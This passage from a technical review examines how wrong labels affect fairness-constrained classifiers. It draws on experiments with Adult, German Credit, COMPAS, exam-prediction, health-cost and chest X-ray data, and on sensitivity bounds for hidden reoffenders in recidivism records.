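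Even at fairly low levels of bias, the unconstrained lender rejects every black applicant, because a default is assumed to lose ten times what a repaid loan earns. At that ratio, a loan pays off only if the chance of repayment is at least 10/11, or about 91%. Once more than about 9% of good borrowers have the wrong label, even a black applicant who is certain to repay appears to fall below 91%. If gains and losses were equal, the lender would reject every black applicant only if more than half of good borrowers had the wrong label.

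All the constraints prevent this exclusion. Demographic parity and equal opportunity still hold on the original data. Equalised odds also largely holds, but Liao and Naghizadeh attribute this to a peculiarity of the credit data. Under equal FPR, the true gap rises from less than 1 point to about 4.

Bias raises the cut-offs for both races under every constraint. Because 88% of the applicants are white, the lender's total profit falls as the bias increases under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Under equal FPR, profit can rise, and with heavily biased data it can exceed the unconstrained lender's profit.

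Liao and Naghizadeh used the reductions method to train logistic regression models on Adult and German Credit. The disadvantaged groups were women in Adult and people under 30 in German Credit. They fitted a straight line to the true gap against the share of flipped labels. The table gives the slopes, converted into percentage points per additional 10% of labels flipped.

| Constraint | Adult: women's positives flipped | Adult: men's negatives flipped | German: younger group's positives flipped | German: older group's negatives flipped |
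|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.19 | 5.44 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Equal FPR | 0.59 | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| Equalised odds | 0.56 | 5.75 | 1.31 | 1.66 |

The results largely follow the theory. On Adult, equal opportunity holds when women's positive labels are flipped to negative, but fails badly when men's negative labels are flipped to positive. On German Credit, it holds under both kinds of error. Liao and Naghizadeh explain that few older borrowers are truly negative, so there are few labels to flip, and that both groups' true positive rates are already high (92% and 85%), so they have little room to rise.

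They also found that constrained classifiers were sometimes more accurate on the original labels than unconstrained ones, and suggested that the constraint stops the model from fitting the biased labels too closely. But the slopes describe only constrained classifiers, so they don't show how large the gap would have been without a constraint.

Ceccon and colleagues flipped positive labels in the disadvantaged group of several datasets and trained only unconstrained classifiers. The table shows four of their eight comparisons, including results for chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and for Folktables, US census data in which the label is whether a person has a job. The second column gives the AUC for predicting a person's group from the other features, with 50% equivalent to guessing.

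| Dataset and disadvantaged group | AUC for predicting the group | True TPR gap: no flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 93% | 8 points | 21 points | 52 points |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | nearly 100% | 1 point | 9 points | 40 points |
| COMPAS, black defendants | 69% | 17 points | 21 points | 21 points |
| Folktables, non-white people | 68% | 5 points | 5 points | 8 points |

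The gap grows most where the features predict the group well. The classifier can then learn that women with a given education and occupation have fewer positive labels, and lower its predictions only for women. Where the features predict the group poorly, as in COMPAS and Folktables, the classifier can't separate the groups as well, so the errors also lower the advantaged group's TPR. A constraint on the gap then has little to correct, even though both groups are worse off.

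Both studies used the Adult dataset with the same kinds of label error and model. When 20% of truly positive women were labeled negative, the true TPR gap rose by 13 points without a fairness constraint. With an equal opportunity constraint, the slope found by Liao and Naghizadeh implies a rise of about 0.4 points. The studies prepared the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

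Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when 20% of positive labels are flipped, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. Leaving the group out reduced the TPR gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the reduction exceeded one standard deviation only on the Adult dataset with people grouped by marital status. There, leaving out the unmarried group also narrowed the gap without any flipped labels.

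### Fairness and accuracy rising together

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, generated both a true label and a biased label for each person instead of treating a dataset's labels as correct. In one experiment, they modelled simulated data on COMPAS but generated true labels that did not depend on group membership. They trained a series of classifiers, each with a heavier penalty than the last on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This penalty is a soft form of demographic parity.

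The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the true labels. A developer who tested only on the biased labels would therefore see a trade-off between fairness and accuracy and might weaken the constraint that was correcting the errors.

The outcome depends on the assumption of equal base rates, as in Blum and Stangl's theorem. If the groups' true labels follow the same distribution, any difference in average predictions is a sign of error, and reducing it can improve accuracy. Wick and colleagues concede that this may seem circular, but reply that the result was not guaranteed, since a random classifier is also fair under their measure but not accurate. They also say that their conclusions do not apply where the assumption is false. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that all the experiments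 used synthetic data.

Wick and colleagues also proposed computing the penalty on people without labels. This made little difference to whether a method could overcome label bias, but it mattered for selection bias, where the labeled sample is unrepresentative. *How to be fair?* reports that only the version with unlabeled data kept its performance and fairness constant under selection bias, because its penalty used an unbiased sample.

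### Direct comparisons

The table compares constrained and unconstrained classifiers trained on the same kind of wrong labels. The second and fourth rows combine results from separate experiments. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, higher scores indicate fairer classifiers.

| Test | Added errors | Constraint | True gap or score, unconstrained → constrained | Fairer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
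| Wang and colleagues, Adult | 30% of women's labels, both directions | Equal opportunity | TPR gap 4.7 → 1.8 points; FPR gap 6.5 → 6.2 | Constrained, but much less accurate |
| Wang and colleagues, Adult, two experiments | The same | Equalised odds | Larger gap 6.5 → 7.2 points | Too close to call; constrained less accurate |
| Liao and Naghizadeh, credit scores | More than 9% of black applicants' positives | Equal opportunity | TPR gap equal to white applicants' whole TPR → about 1 point | Constrained |
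| Ceccon and colleagues and Liao and Naghizadeh, Adult | 20% of women's positives | Equal opportunity | Increase in TPR gap 13 → 0.4 points | Constrained |
| Wu and colleagues, Adult, first test | 30–40%, uniform or instance-dependent | Demographic parity | Score 26–32 → 24–31 | Too close to call; constrained less accurate |
| Wu and colleagues, Adult, second test | 10–40%, instance-dependent | Demographic parity | Score 14–34 → 30–40 | Constrained, perhaps partly because it could not use gender |
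| Wu and colleagues, Bank | 10–40%, instance-dependent | Demographic parity | Score 18–35 → 18–43 | Too close to call |
| Wick and colleagues, simulated COMPAS | Simulated bias against one group | Demographic parity penalty | Gap shrinks as the penalty grows | Constrained, and more accurate |

None of these tests clearly shows a constraint widening the gap it was meant to close. The constraints did best when the errors turned positives into negatives in the disadvantaged group, as the recovery theorems predict. When women's labels in Adult had errors in both directions, the constraints barely changed the FPR gap and lowered accuracy, including for men.

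The evidence is limited, and five of the eight rows use Adult. The theory predicts that equal opportunity widens the true gap when the advantaged group's negatives are labeled positive, but no row directly compares the gap with and without the constraint in that case. The slope of 5.44 on Adult shows that the constraint stops working under such errors, but the unconstrained gap may grow as well.

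### What the cited experiments measured

Later papers describe the evidence for harm as broader than it is. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, credit four works with experiments showing that constraints on noisy labels can reduce accuracy for groups without label noise. Wu and colleagues had cited the same four works for nearly the same statement. The four address different questions:

- Wang and colleagues did measure this harm. In their equal opportunity test on Adult, accuracy for men fell by 7 points.
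- Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova proposed a sensitivity analysis, a way to examine how fair a model would be under different assumptions about errors in the labels. Wang and colleagues themselves describe that work as being about evaluating fairness, not about training.
- Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019), mainly studied errors in people's recorded group, not in their labels.
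- Liu and Wang (2021) asked when adding label noise, so that the groups' error rates match, can be beneficial.

Sulaiman and Roy also cite Wang and colleagues for the claim that label noise can make fairness-aware algorithms more biased than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' main experiments include no ordinary classifier, and in the one test that includes one, the fairness constraint reduced the TPR and FPR gaps. The claim matches one by Wu and colleagues, who base it on four differences of less than 2 points.

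## Sensitivity analysis of criminal justice records

In real arrest records nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers cannot check a classifier's predictions against the true labels. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova ask how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn a finding about fairness. This approach, called sensitivity analysis, comes from studies of cause and effect. Researchers who find that a drug works, for example, may also report how large an unmeasured difference between patients would have to be to account for the result.

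### Hidden reoffenders and the bounds

Fogliato and colleagues define α as the share of a group's members who are hidden reoffenders, meaning they reoffended but were not rearrested. It equals the true reoffence rate minus the recorded rearrest rate, and is smaller than the share of reoffenders whom the police miss. If police rearrest 40 of 100 people and another 10 reoffend without being rearrested, α is 0.10, but the police have missed 10 of the 50 reoffenders, or 20%.

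For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that all black defendants' labels are correct, though they admit both assumptions are implausible. One can therefore read α as the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with black ones. They assume nothing about which white reoffenders escape arrest, so the noise can depend on any feature of the person.

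Let TP, FP, TN and FN be a group's recorded counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Let H be the number of hidden reoffenders, and H₁ the number of them whom the classifier flagged as high risk. Each flagged hidden reoffender is a recorded false positive who is really a true positive, and each unflagged one is a recorded true negative who is really a false negative. The true FPR, false negative rate (FNR) and PPV are therefore

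true FPR = (FP − H₁) / (FP + TN − H)

true FNR = (FN + H − H₁) / (FN + TP + H)

true PPV = (TP + H₁) / (TP + FP)

The choice of α fixes H, but H₁ could be anything from zero to H, provided the group has at least H recorded false positives and H recorded true negatives. Putting in the two extremes gives the bounds:

(FP − H) / (FP + TN − H) ≤ true FPR ≤ FP / (FP + TN − H)

FN / (FN + TP + H) ≤ true FNR ≤ (FN + H) / (FN + TP + H)

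TP / (TP + FP) ≤ true PPV ≤ (TP + H) / (TP + FP)

### COMPAS if both races reoffended equally often

A common reading of the COMPAS dispute is that the racial gaps in error rates come only from different rates of reoffending, and would disappear if those rates were equal. Fogliato and colleagues test this by setting α to 0.12, which raises the white reoffence rate to the rate recorded for black defendants.

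The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above 4 out of 10 as high risk. Of 2,454 white defendants, 505 were true positives, 349 false positives, 1,139 true negatives and 461 false negatives. Their rearrest rate was 39%, compared with 51% for the 3,696 black defendants. If α is 0.12, 294 white reoffenders are hidden, and the true total would be 1,260 instead of 966. The upper bound on the white FPR would then be 349 / (1,488 − 294), or 29%.

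The table gives the true rates for white defendants for different shares of hidden reoffenders rated high risk.

| | White, observed | White, true: 0% rated high | 23% rated high | 52% rated high | 100% rated high | Black, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 23% | 29% | 23% | 16% | 5% | 45% |
| FNR | 48% | 60% | 54% | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| PPV | 59% | 59% | 67% | 77% | 94% | 63% |

No matter which white defendants are the hidden reoffenders, the white FPR stays well below the black FPR, and the white FNR stays above the black FNR. Fogliato and colleagues write in one place that every measure could be equal at α = 0.12, but the bounds show that parity in FPR and FNR is infeasible, as they write elsewhere.

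At least one gap grows however COMPAS divided the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores. The FPR gap grows if COMPAS rated more than 23% of them high risk, and the FNR gap grows if it rated less than 52% of them high risk, so both gaps grow between those values. The FNR gap would shrink only if COMPAS had rated a larger share of hidden reoffenders high risk than of recorded ones, which Fogliato and colleagues think unlikely.

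Predictive value is much more sensitive. The groups' PPVs are equal if COMPAS rated 11% of the hidden reoffenders high risk. Above 22%, the gap is reversed and larger than the observed 4 points, so a high score is a stronger sign of reoffending for a white defendant than for a black one. The finding that COMPAS's defenders relied on is therefore easier to overturn than ProPublica's.

Raising α further still doesn't support the claim that the error-rate gaps are an artefact. No number of hidden reoffenders could bring the white FNR below 35%, the value it would take if all 349 false positives had really reoffended. FPR parity would require about 710 hidden reoffenders, none of them rated high risk, which would put the white reoffence rate at 68%.

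The extremes are unlikely. Fogliato and colleagues simulated records in which the chance of arrest rises or falls with a person's risk, and the hidden reoffenders were always spread across high and low scores. If police miss white reoffenders at random, the column for 52% applies, because COMPAS rated 52% of the recorded white reoffenders high risk. The FNR then stays at 48%, which follows from the algebra of one-sided noise, and the FPR gap widens from 21 to 29 points.

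Dropping the assumption about black defendants' labels widens the range of possible gaps. Each group's bounds depend only on its own records, so one can calculate them separately and compare the extremes. If α is 0.12 for white defendants and 0.05 for black defendants, the true FPR gap lies between 9 and 45 points and the true FNR gap between 2 and 34. Both gaps keep their direction, but the FNR gap could be close to zero.

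Equal accuracy measured by AUC, which the maker of COMPAS also cited, is no more robust to label noise than equal PPVs. The observed AUC is about 69% for both races. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the true AUC for white defendants lies between 63% and 76% at α = 0.05, and between 51% and 84% at α = 0.12. At the higher α, the score could predict little better than chance for white defendants, or much better than the observed AUC suggests.

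The Broward County file also contains errors that α does not account for. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found incorrect matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. These mismatches can attribute one person's arrest to another, which violates the assumption of no false positives. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found a processing error that raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the 12-point difference between the races may also be inexact.

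### How few errors change a calibration test

Fogliato and colleagues use a logistic regression to test whether COMPAS is calibrated by race. The regression predicts rearrest from the score and the defendant's race, and the score passes if race adds nothing statistically significant. COMPAS passes on the recorded labels. But if some white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, white defendants would reoffend more often than black defendants with the same score, and the score would understate white defendants' risk.

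If 4% of the white defendants (α = 0.04, about 100 people) are hidden reoffenders, COMPAS fails the test for some choices of who they are. At α = 0.07, about 170 people, it fails for every choice. Equalising the two races' reoffence rates would require α = 0.12, so if the races reoffend equally often and black defendants' labels are correct, COMPAS cannot pass this test on true labels.

A chi-squared test, which compares the races separately at each of the ten scores, is even more fragile. Fogliato and colleagues find that as few as 20 hidden reoffenders, about 2% of the white reoffenders, would make COMPAS fail the test. All 20 would need a score of 8, where the recorded rearrest rates of the two races already differ most. If at most 10% of the reoffenders at each score can be hidden, the minimum rises only to 30, with 12 at a score of 6 and 9 each at 7 and 8.

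A risk score can fail a significance test for calibration even when its miscalibration is small. With more defendants in the data, an even smaller α would be enough for COMPAS to fail. Label errors in the two groups can also offset each other. When Fogliato and colleagues corrected the labels of both races using noise rates estimated from the data, COMPAS still passed the regression test. That result depends on unreliable estimates of the noise rates and on the assumption that errors occur at random within each race.

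Records from Pennsylvania show the opposite case, in which a risk score fails a fairness test on the recorded labels but might pass it on the true ones. The state's sentencing commission had reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues could not use that tool, so they built a similar one from data on everyone sentenced in the state's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006. They tested it on 55,031 people.

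Their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the tool's error. In the regression, the coefficient for white offenders is negative, which means they were rearrested less often than black offenders with the same score, so the tool overestimates their risk. A later passage says the tool underestimates it. The coefficient must be right, because adding hidden white reoffenders could repair the calibration only if the tool overestimates their risk.

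For the tool to be calibrated, the records would have to be missing 1,001 white reoffenders, nearly nine-tenths of them in the top five score bands. The records show 13,552 white reoffenders, so police would need to have missed 6.9% of all white reoffenders and no black reoffenders. In the regression test, calibration is possible for α between about 0.03 and 0.13. Above 0.13, the tool might underestimate white offenders' risk instead.

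Correcting the tool by lowering white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rates would increase the difference in how the courts treat the two races. The apparent error in those scores might come entirely from a small difference between the races in the chance of arrest.

### Two constrained classifiers on the same records

In Supplement C of their paper, Fogliato and colleagues apply the bounds to four classifiers on the COMPAS data. Unlike the experiments with added errors, this comparison leaves the recorded labels alone and asks what the true gaps could be. Two of the classifiers use a fairness method:

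- FERM, a method by Donini and colleagues that trains a linear classifier to satisfy equal opportunity approximately.
- A logistic regression adjusted after training by the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, also to satisfy equal opportunity.

The other two classifiers are an ordinary logistic regression and the COMPAS score itself with a cut-off of 6 instead of 4. Fogliato and colleagues trained the models on 70% of the defendants and tested all four classifiers on the rest. The models used race, sex, age, juvenile record, earlier arrests and the degree of the current charge. To make the classifiers comparable, they set the cut-offs so that each flagged about 30% of defendants.

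| Classifier | Could the error rates be equal on true labels? | At α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| FERM | Yes, for α above 0.08 | Close to parity if a third of hidden reoffenders are flagged |
| Adjusted logistic regression | Yes, for α above 0.08 | Parity possible for some allocations |
| Ordinary logistic regression | No, for any α up to 0.2 | Parity impossible |
| COMPAS, cut-off of 6 | No, for any α up to 0.2 | Parity impossible |

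Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the fairness-promoting methods perform better under label noise than the unconstrained ones. This conclusion is better supported for the unconstrained classifiers. If the two assumptions hold and α is at most 0.2, these classifiers have unequal true error rates wherever the hidden reoffenders are. For the constrained classifiers, the bounds show only that the true error rates could be equal. Other allocations of the hidden reoffenders with the same α would leave a gap.

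FERM comes close to parity at α = 0.12 if it flags a third of the hidden reoffenders. It flags 30% of all defendants, a similar rate, so the reoffenders who escaped arrest would have to resemble average defendants more than recorded reoffenders, and nobody knows whether they do.

The result fits the theory for one-sided noise, in which an equal opportunity constraint still holds when random errors turn positives into negatives. It does not support the claim that constraints make classifiers less fair when labels are noisy. The test is also narrow, since it covers one dataset and one direction of error, with all the errors in one group. The supplement does not report how accurate the four classifiers would be on true labels.

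### Whose offences go unrecorded?

Assuming that all the hidden reoffenders are white defendants makes sense for drug offences, because black Americans are more likely to be arrested for similar behaviour. For violent crime, the evidence suggests the opposite. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) studied arrests in 16 states and reported the share of violent incidents known to the police that led to an arrest.

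| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Tennessee shows how geography produces much of this difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for black offenders.

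The study offers two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into cases in poor, mainly black areas, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A regression also could not isolate the effect of race, because the estimated effect changed in size and even direction depending on the sample of offences.

Many offences never reach the police. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) use a national survey of crime victims to estimate how many. They first model the chance that an offence becomes known to the police, given details such as the injury, the weapon and the ages and races of those involved. They then use these estimates to weight police records, so a recorded offence counts as two if the police learn of only half the offences of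 its type.

The study estimates that police learn of about half of violent offences and make an arrest in about a fifth. White offenders are still arrested slightly more often on average, but the racial differences are mostly small once the model accounts for the type of crime and for unreported offences. Robbery is an exception in part of the analysis. The method assumes that similar offences are equally likely to become known in the survey and in the police data, and it covers only crimes where the victim could usually see the offender.

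These figures cannot be used directly as a value of α, because they are measured per offence and α is measured per person. Someone who commits five offences, each with an independent 20% chance of arrest, has a 67% chance of at least one arrest. In the COMPAS records, police rearrested 1,901 of 3,696 black defendants. If they had missed four-fifths of black reoffenders, there would have been more than 9,500 reoffenders, which exceeds the number of defendants, so the figure for offences cannot apply to people.

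The violent-crime evidence casts doubt on the assumption that only white defendants' labels are wrong. If the hidden reoffenders are instead all black, with an α of 0.05, and police miss them at random, the FPR gap in COMPAS narrows from 21 to 18 points, while the PPV gap widens from 4 to 10. COMPAS would then understate the risk of black defendants. Rearrest in the COMPAS file covers drug offences as well as violence, so the errors could lean in either direction overall.

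The differences between places also affect training. Suppose 40% of defendants in both Memphis and Nashville go on to commit one simple assault known to the police. At the arrest rates above, about 10% of defendants in Memphis would have a recorded rearrest, compared with 22% in Nashville. A tool trained on these labels would underestimate the risk of people with features common in Memphis. Similarly, a sex offender may get a lower score than someone equally likely to commit an assault, because rape leads to arrest less often. Fogliato and colleagues warn that trying to remove such bias using only rearrest data could make it worse.

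Adding location to the model does not solve the problem. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show that an extra feature can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of behaviour worse. They recommend leaving a feature out if, given the other features, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* gives the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. Living there makes rearrest more likely, but a model trained on arrests treats it as a sign of future crime.

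Some authorities use a label other than arrest, such as conviction or return to prison. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the risk tool *RisCanvi*, used in Catalan prisons since 2009, favours conviction over arrest because courts examine the evidence and because arrest rates often differ between groups. Return to prison can be a wrong label when courts are slow, because someone may finish one sentence and then go back to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began. That person gets a positive label without having reoffended, and a model that allows only for hidden reoffenders leaves out this error.

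### Later methods

Fogliato and colleagues derived their bounds by hand, so each new assumption requires a new derivation. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates the calculation of such bounds. The auditor draws a causal graph showing what may influence the recorded label, sets a limit on how often that label can differ from the true one, and adds any other assumptions. A program then searches all the populations that fit both the data and the assumptions for the highest and lowest possible values of the fairness measure. It needs only each person's group, recorded label and prediction, not their features.

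On COMPAS, the program reproduced the earlier bounds exactly. Fawkes and colleagues then reversed the direction of the errors, allowing false positives in the labels but no missed reoffenders. The claim of equal error rates still fails, based on the counts above. If 12% of black defendants had a rearrest on record but had not reoffended, the two races' reoffence rates would again be equal, but the black FPR would be at least 36% and the black FNR at most 37%, compared with 23% and 48% for white defendants.

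When Fawkes and colleagues instead assumed the errors were random among people with the same race and true label, the bounds on FPR and PPV became much narrower and FNR was known exactly. They point out that narrow bounds can give false confidence if the assumption behind them is wrong, and advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible.

Fawkes and colleagues also examined 14 fairness datasets and judged that 69% use a doubtful proxy for the true outcome. Many have other problems, such as missing people. *Ground(less) Truth*, a 2023 framework for proxy labels, likewise lists pretrial risk assessment as a case where measurement error occurs alongside selection bias and unobserved factors. Fawkes and colleagues found that 5% wrong labels combined with 5% missing people allowed the largest possible gap for a classifier trained on Adult to satisfy equalised odds.

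The 5% is a share of everyone in the data, so the errors can affect a much larger share of one group. If all the wrong labels belonged to women, who make up about a third of Adult, they would affect 15% of women, more than the 11% with high incomes. The bound describes this kind of worst case, not the effect of ordinary errors at a 5% rate.

Across the datasets, demographic parity was the least sensitive measure and predictive parity the most. Equalised odds was more sensitive than the FPR or FNR gap alone, because Fawkes and colleagues define it as the larger of the two. The ranking agrees with the COMPAS results, where a few hidden reoffenders reverse the PPV gap but no number of them can remove the FNR gap.

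In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use COMPAS to bound how far race, age and sex affect the score itself, a causal question that the data alone cannot settle. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking whether a recidivism model predicts rearrest better than it predicts something it should not be measuring, such as being under 25. Passing would not show that the model predicts offending, because the test uses rearrest as a stand-in for offending, a choice described in the paper as debatable.

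*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with choosing a classifier rather than auditing one. It bounds the fairness-accuracy frontier, the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any classifier could achieve, when outcomes are known only for some people. Comparing a classifier with the frontier requires making the same assumption about the missing outcomes for both, because an assumption that changes the classifier's error rate also changes the best achievable rate. When fairness is measured by demographic parity, the missing outcomes make only the accuracy uncertain.

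## Comparisons of recorded labels with better ones

Researchers use sensitivity analysis to work out what would follow if some labels were wrong. When they have a second, more trustworthy label for the same people, they can count the wrong labels. Such datasets are rare and often small, and most studies that use them measure the distortion without testing a fairness constraint. The closest test of constraints uses data on 856 school students, which includes both their actual exam results and other people's guesses of those results.

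### Guessed and actual exam results

Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, used public data on whether each student passed an exam. They asked volunteers to predict the results, which gave every student a second label shaped by human prejudice. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, explains that each volunteer saw profiles of eight students, ranked them by expected performance and guessed their grades. The profiles included facts such as study time and alcohol consumption, and a first name that revealed the student's sex. Some volunteers first saw examples or statistics suggesting that boys do worse at school. In a pilot study, people had predicted lower grades for some profiles when the name was male than when it was female, so sex itself affected at least some of the guesses.

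The exam results work well as true labels because every student sat the exam, though Lenders points out that students may have had unequal chances to prepare.

Lenders turned the rankings into pass-or-fail labels by marking the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest as passing. The other four apparently kept their actual results. If so, half of the "biased" labels are correct by construction.

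| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Actually passed | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Labelled as passing | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Passing students labelled as failing | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Failing students labelled as passing | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

The guesses turn a 3.5-percentage-point gap in pass rates into an 18-point gap. Unlike the errors in Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem, these errors go in both directions and affect both sexes. The errors also depend on students' habits. Students who studied for less than two hours make up a third of the total but account for 94 of the 159 wrong "fail" labels. Among students who drank heavily, wrong "fail" labels were slightly more common for girls (37%) than for boys (34%), but far more boys drank heavily. Part of the bias against boys therefore comes from stereotypes about behaviour more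 common among boys.

Lenders trained classifiers on these labels with four fairness methods and tested them on the actual results:

- Massaging changes some boys' labels from fail to pass and some girls' labels from pass to fail before training. It picks the students with the help of a classifier's ranking.
- Situation testing looks for individual students whose labels seem discriminatory, by comparing them with similar students, and corrects those labels before training.
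- The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues imposes demographic parity during training.
- Meta-fair learning also aims at demographic parity, but builds its own classifier instead of adjusting a standard one.

Massaging and the reductions method had looked successful on the guessed labels. Both brought the predicted pass rates of boys and girls closer together, but they predicted the actual results less accurately than ordinary training on the same labels. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because more boys are predicted to pass, but not necessarily the ones who did. (One sentence in the thesis ranks ordinary training last for accuracy as well as fairness, which contradicts this finding and Lenders's conclusion from it.) Situation testing worked well with logistic regression. Meta-fair learning kept an acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap between boys and girls.

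The counts in the table help explain how fairness can improve while accuracy falls. To equalise the pass rates in the labels by swapping, a developer has to relabel 38 boys as passing and 38 girls as failing. Of the boys labelled as failing, 58% had really passed, so relabelling 38 of them at random would correct about 22 labels and make 16 wrong. But 95% of the girls labelled as passing had really passed, so relabelling 38 of them at random would correct 2 labels and make 36 wrong. The share of correct labels would drop from 79% to 75%. Relabelling 76 boys and no girls would close the same gap and raise the share to 80%. Massaging does better than random swaps if its ranking is good, which may be why the results varied with the type of classifier.

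Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, got a more favourable result from the same students. They trained neural networks on the guessed labels with ten fairness methods, including the reductions method, and varied how strongly each method enforced fairness. Fairer predictions were less accurate when measured on the guessed labels but more accurate when measured on the actual results, as Wick and colleagues had found in simulations. The theory predicts this for demographic parity, since boys and girls actually pass at similar rates.

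The two studies' findings differ on whether fairness methods raise or lower accuracy on the actual results, perhaps because Lenders used the methods' default settings and additional types of classifier. In both, the guessed labels were a poor basis for choosing a method. Defrance and colleagues found that the methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guessed labels did worse on the actual results.

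*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal when comparing its own method, which models the label errors explicitly, with two standard ones: massaging and separate cut-offs chosen to satisfy demographic parity. The standard methods appeared better on the guessed labels, but the new method had the higher F1 score (a combination of true positive rate and positive predictive value) on the actual results. However, the new method had the advantage of being given the error rates.

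All three studies use the same 856 students, only 149 of whom failed, so they do not confirm one another independently. The harm Lenders reports is a loss of accuracy, and none of the three studies shows a constraint widening the gap in pass rates.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They linked the scores to insurance claims, diagnoses, laboratory tests and measurements such as blood pressure. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to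 consider those above the 55th.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted costs. Because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than white patients (1.9 compared with 1.2), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

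Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Costs are amounts rather than yes-or-no labels, so they have no flip rates, but on average their errors make Black patients look healthier than they are.

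Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias and did not test a constraint. Their figures nevertheless suggest what two common constraints would have done:

- Demographic parity would have made matters worse. Black patients were about 12% of the sample, so at 17.7% of those selected they were already over-represented. Selecting both races at the same rate would have cut their share to about 12%, when equal treatment of equally sick patients called for 46.5%.
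- Equal calibration on costs would probably have changed little. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out in returning to this case, the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

Demographic parity fails here because the two groups' true needs differ, a difference the cost data partly hide. The direct remedy is to choose a better outcome to predict. The 2025 study compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, is enough to identify the least biased label.

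### The dispute over chest X-rays

In public collections of chest X-rays, software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. The label "no finding" means the report mentions no disease. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict this label in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They used three such collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in all. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease for whom the classifier predicts "no finding". Since "no finding" is the positive label, this is a false positive rate.

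In MIMIC-CXR, the largest collection, underdiagnosis was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured by Medicaid, which mostly covers people with low incomes. Rates were often even higher for patients in two of these groups. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, underdiagnosis was instead more common for men and people over 80, although the collection contained few people that old.

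Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered whether noisy labels could explain the gaps. Random errors in both directions would raise both underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis (calling a healthy patient ill), but groups with high underdiagnosis generally had low overdiagnosis. They concluded that the classifiers were selectively calling under-served patients healthy. They added that the labels come from clinical records and may contain doctors' biases, and that nobody had checked how well the labelling software works for each group. *CheXclusion* (2020) had already described such labels as "silver" at best and warned that their errors could compound other biases.

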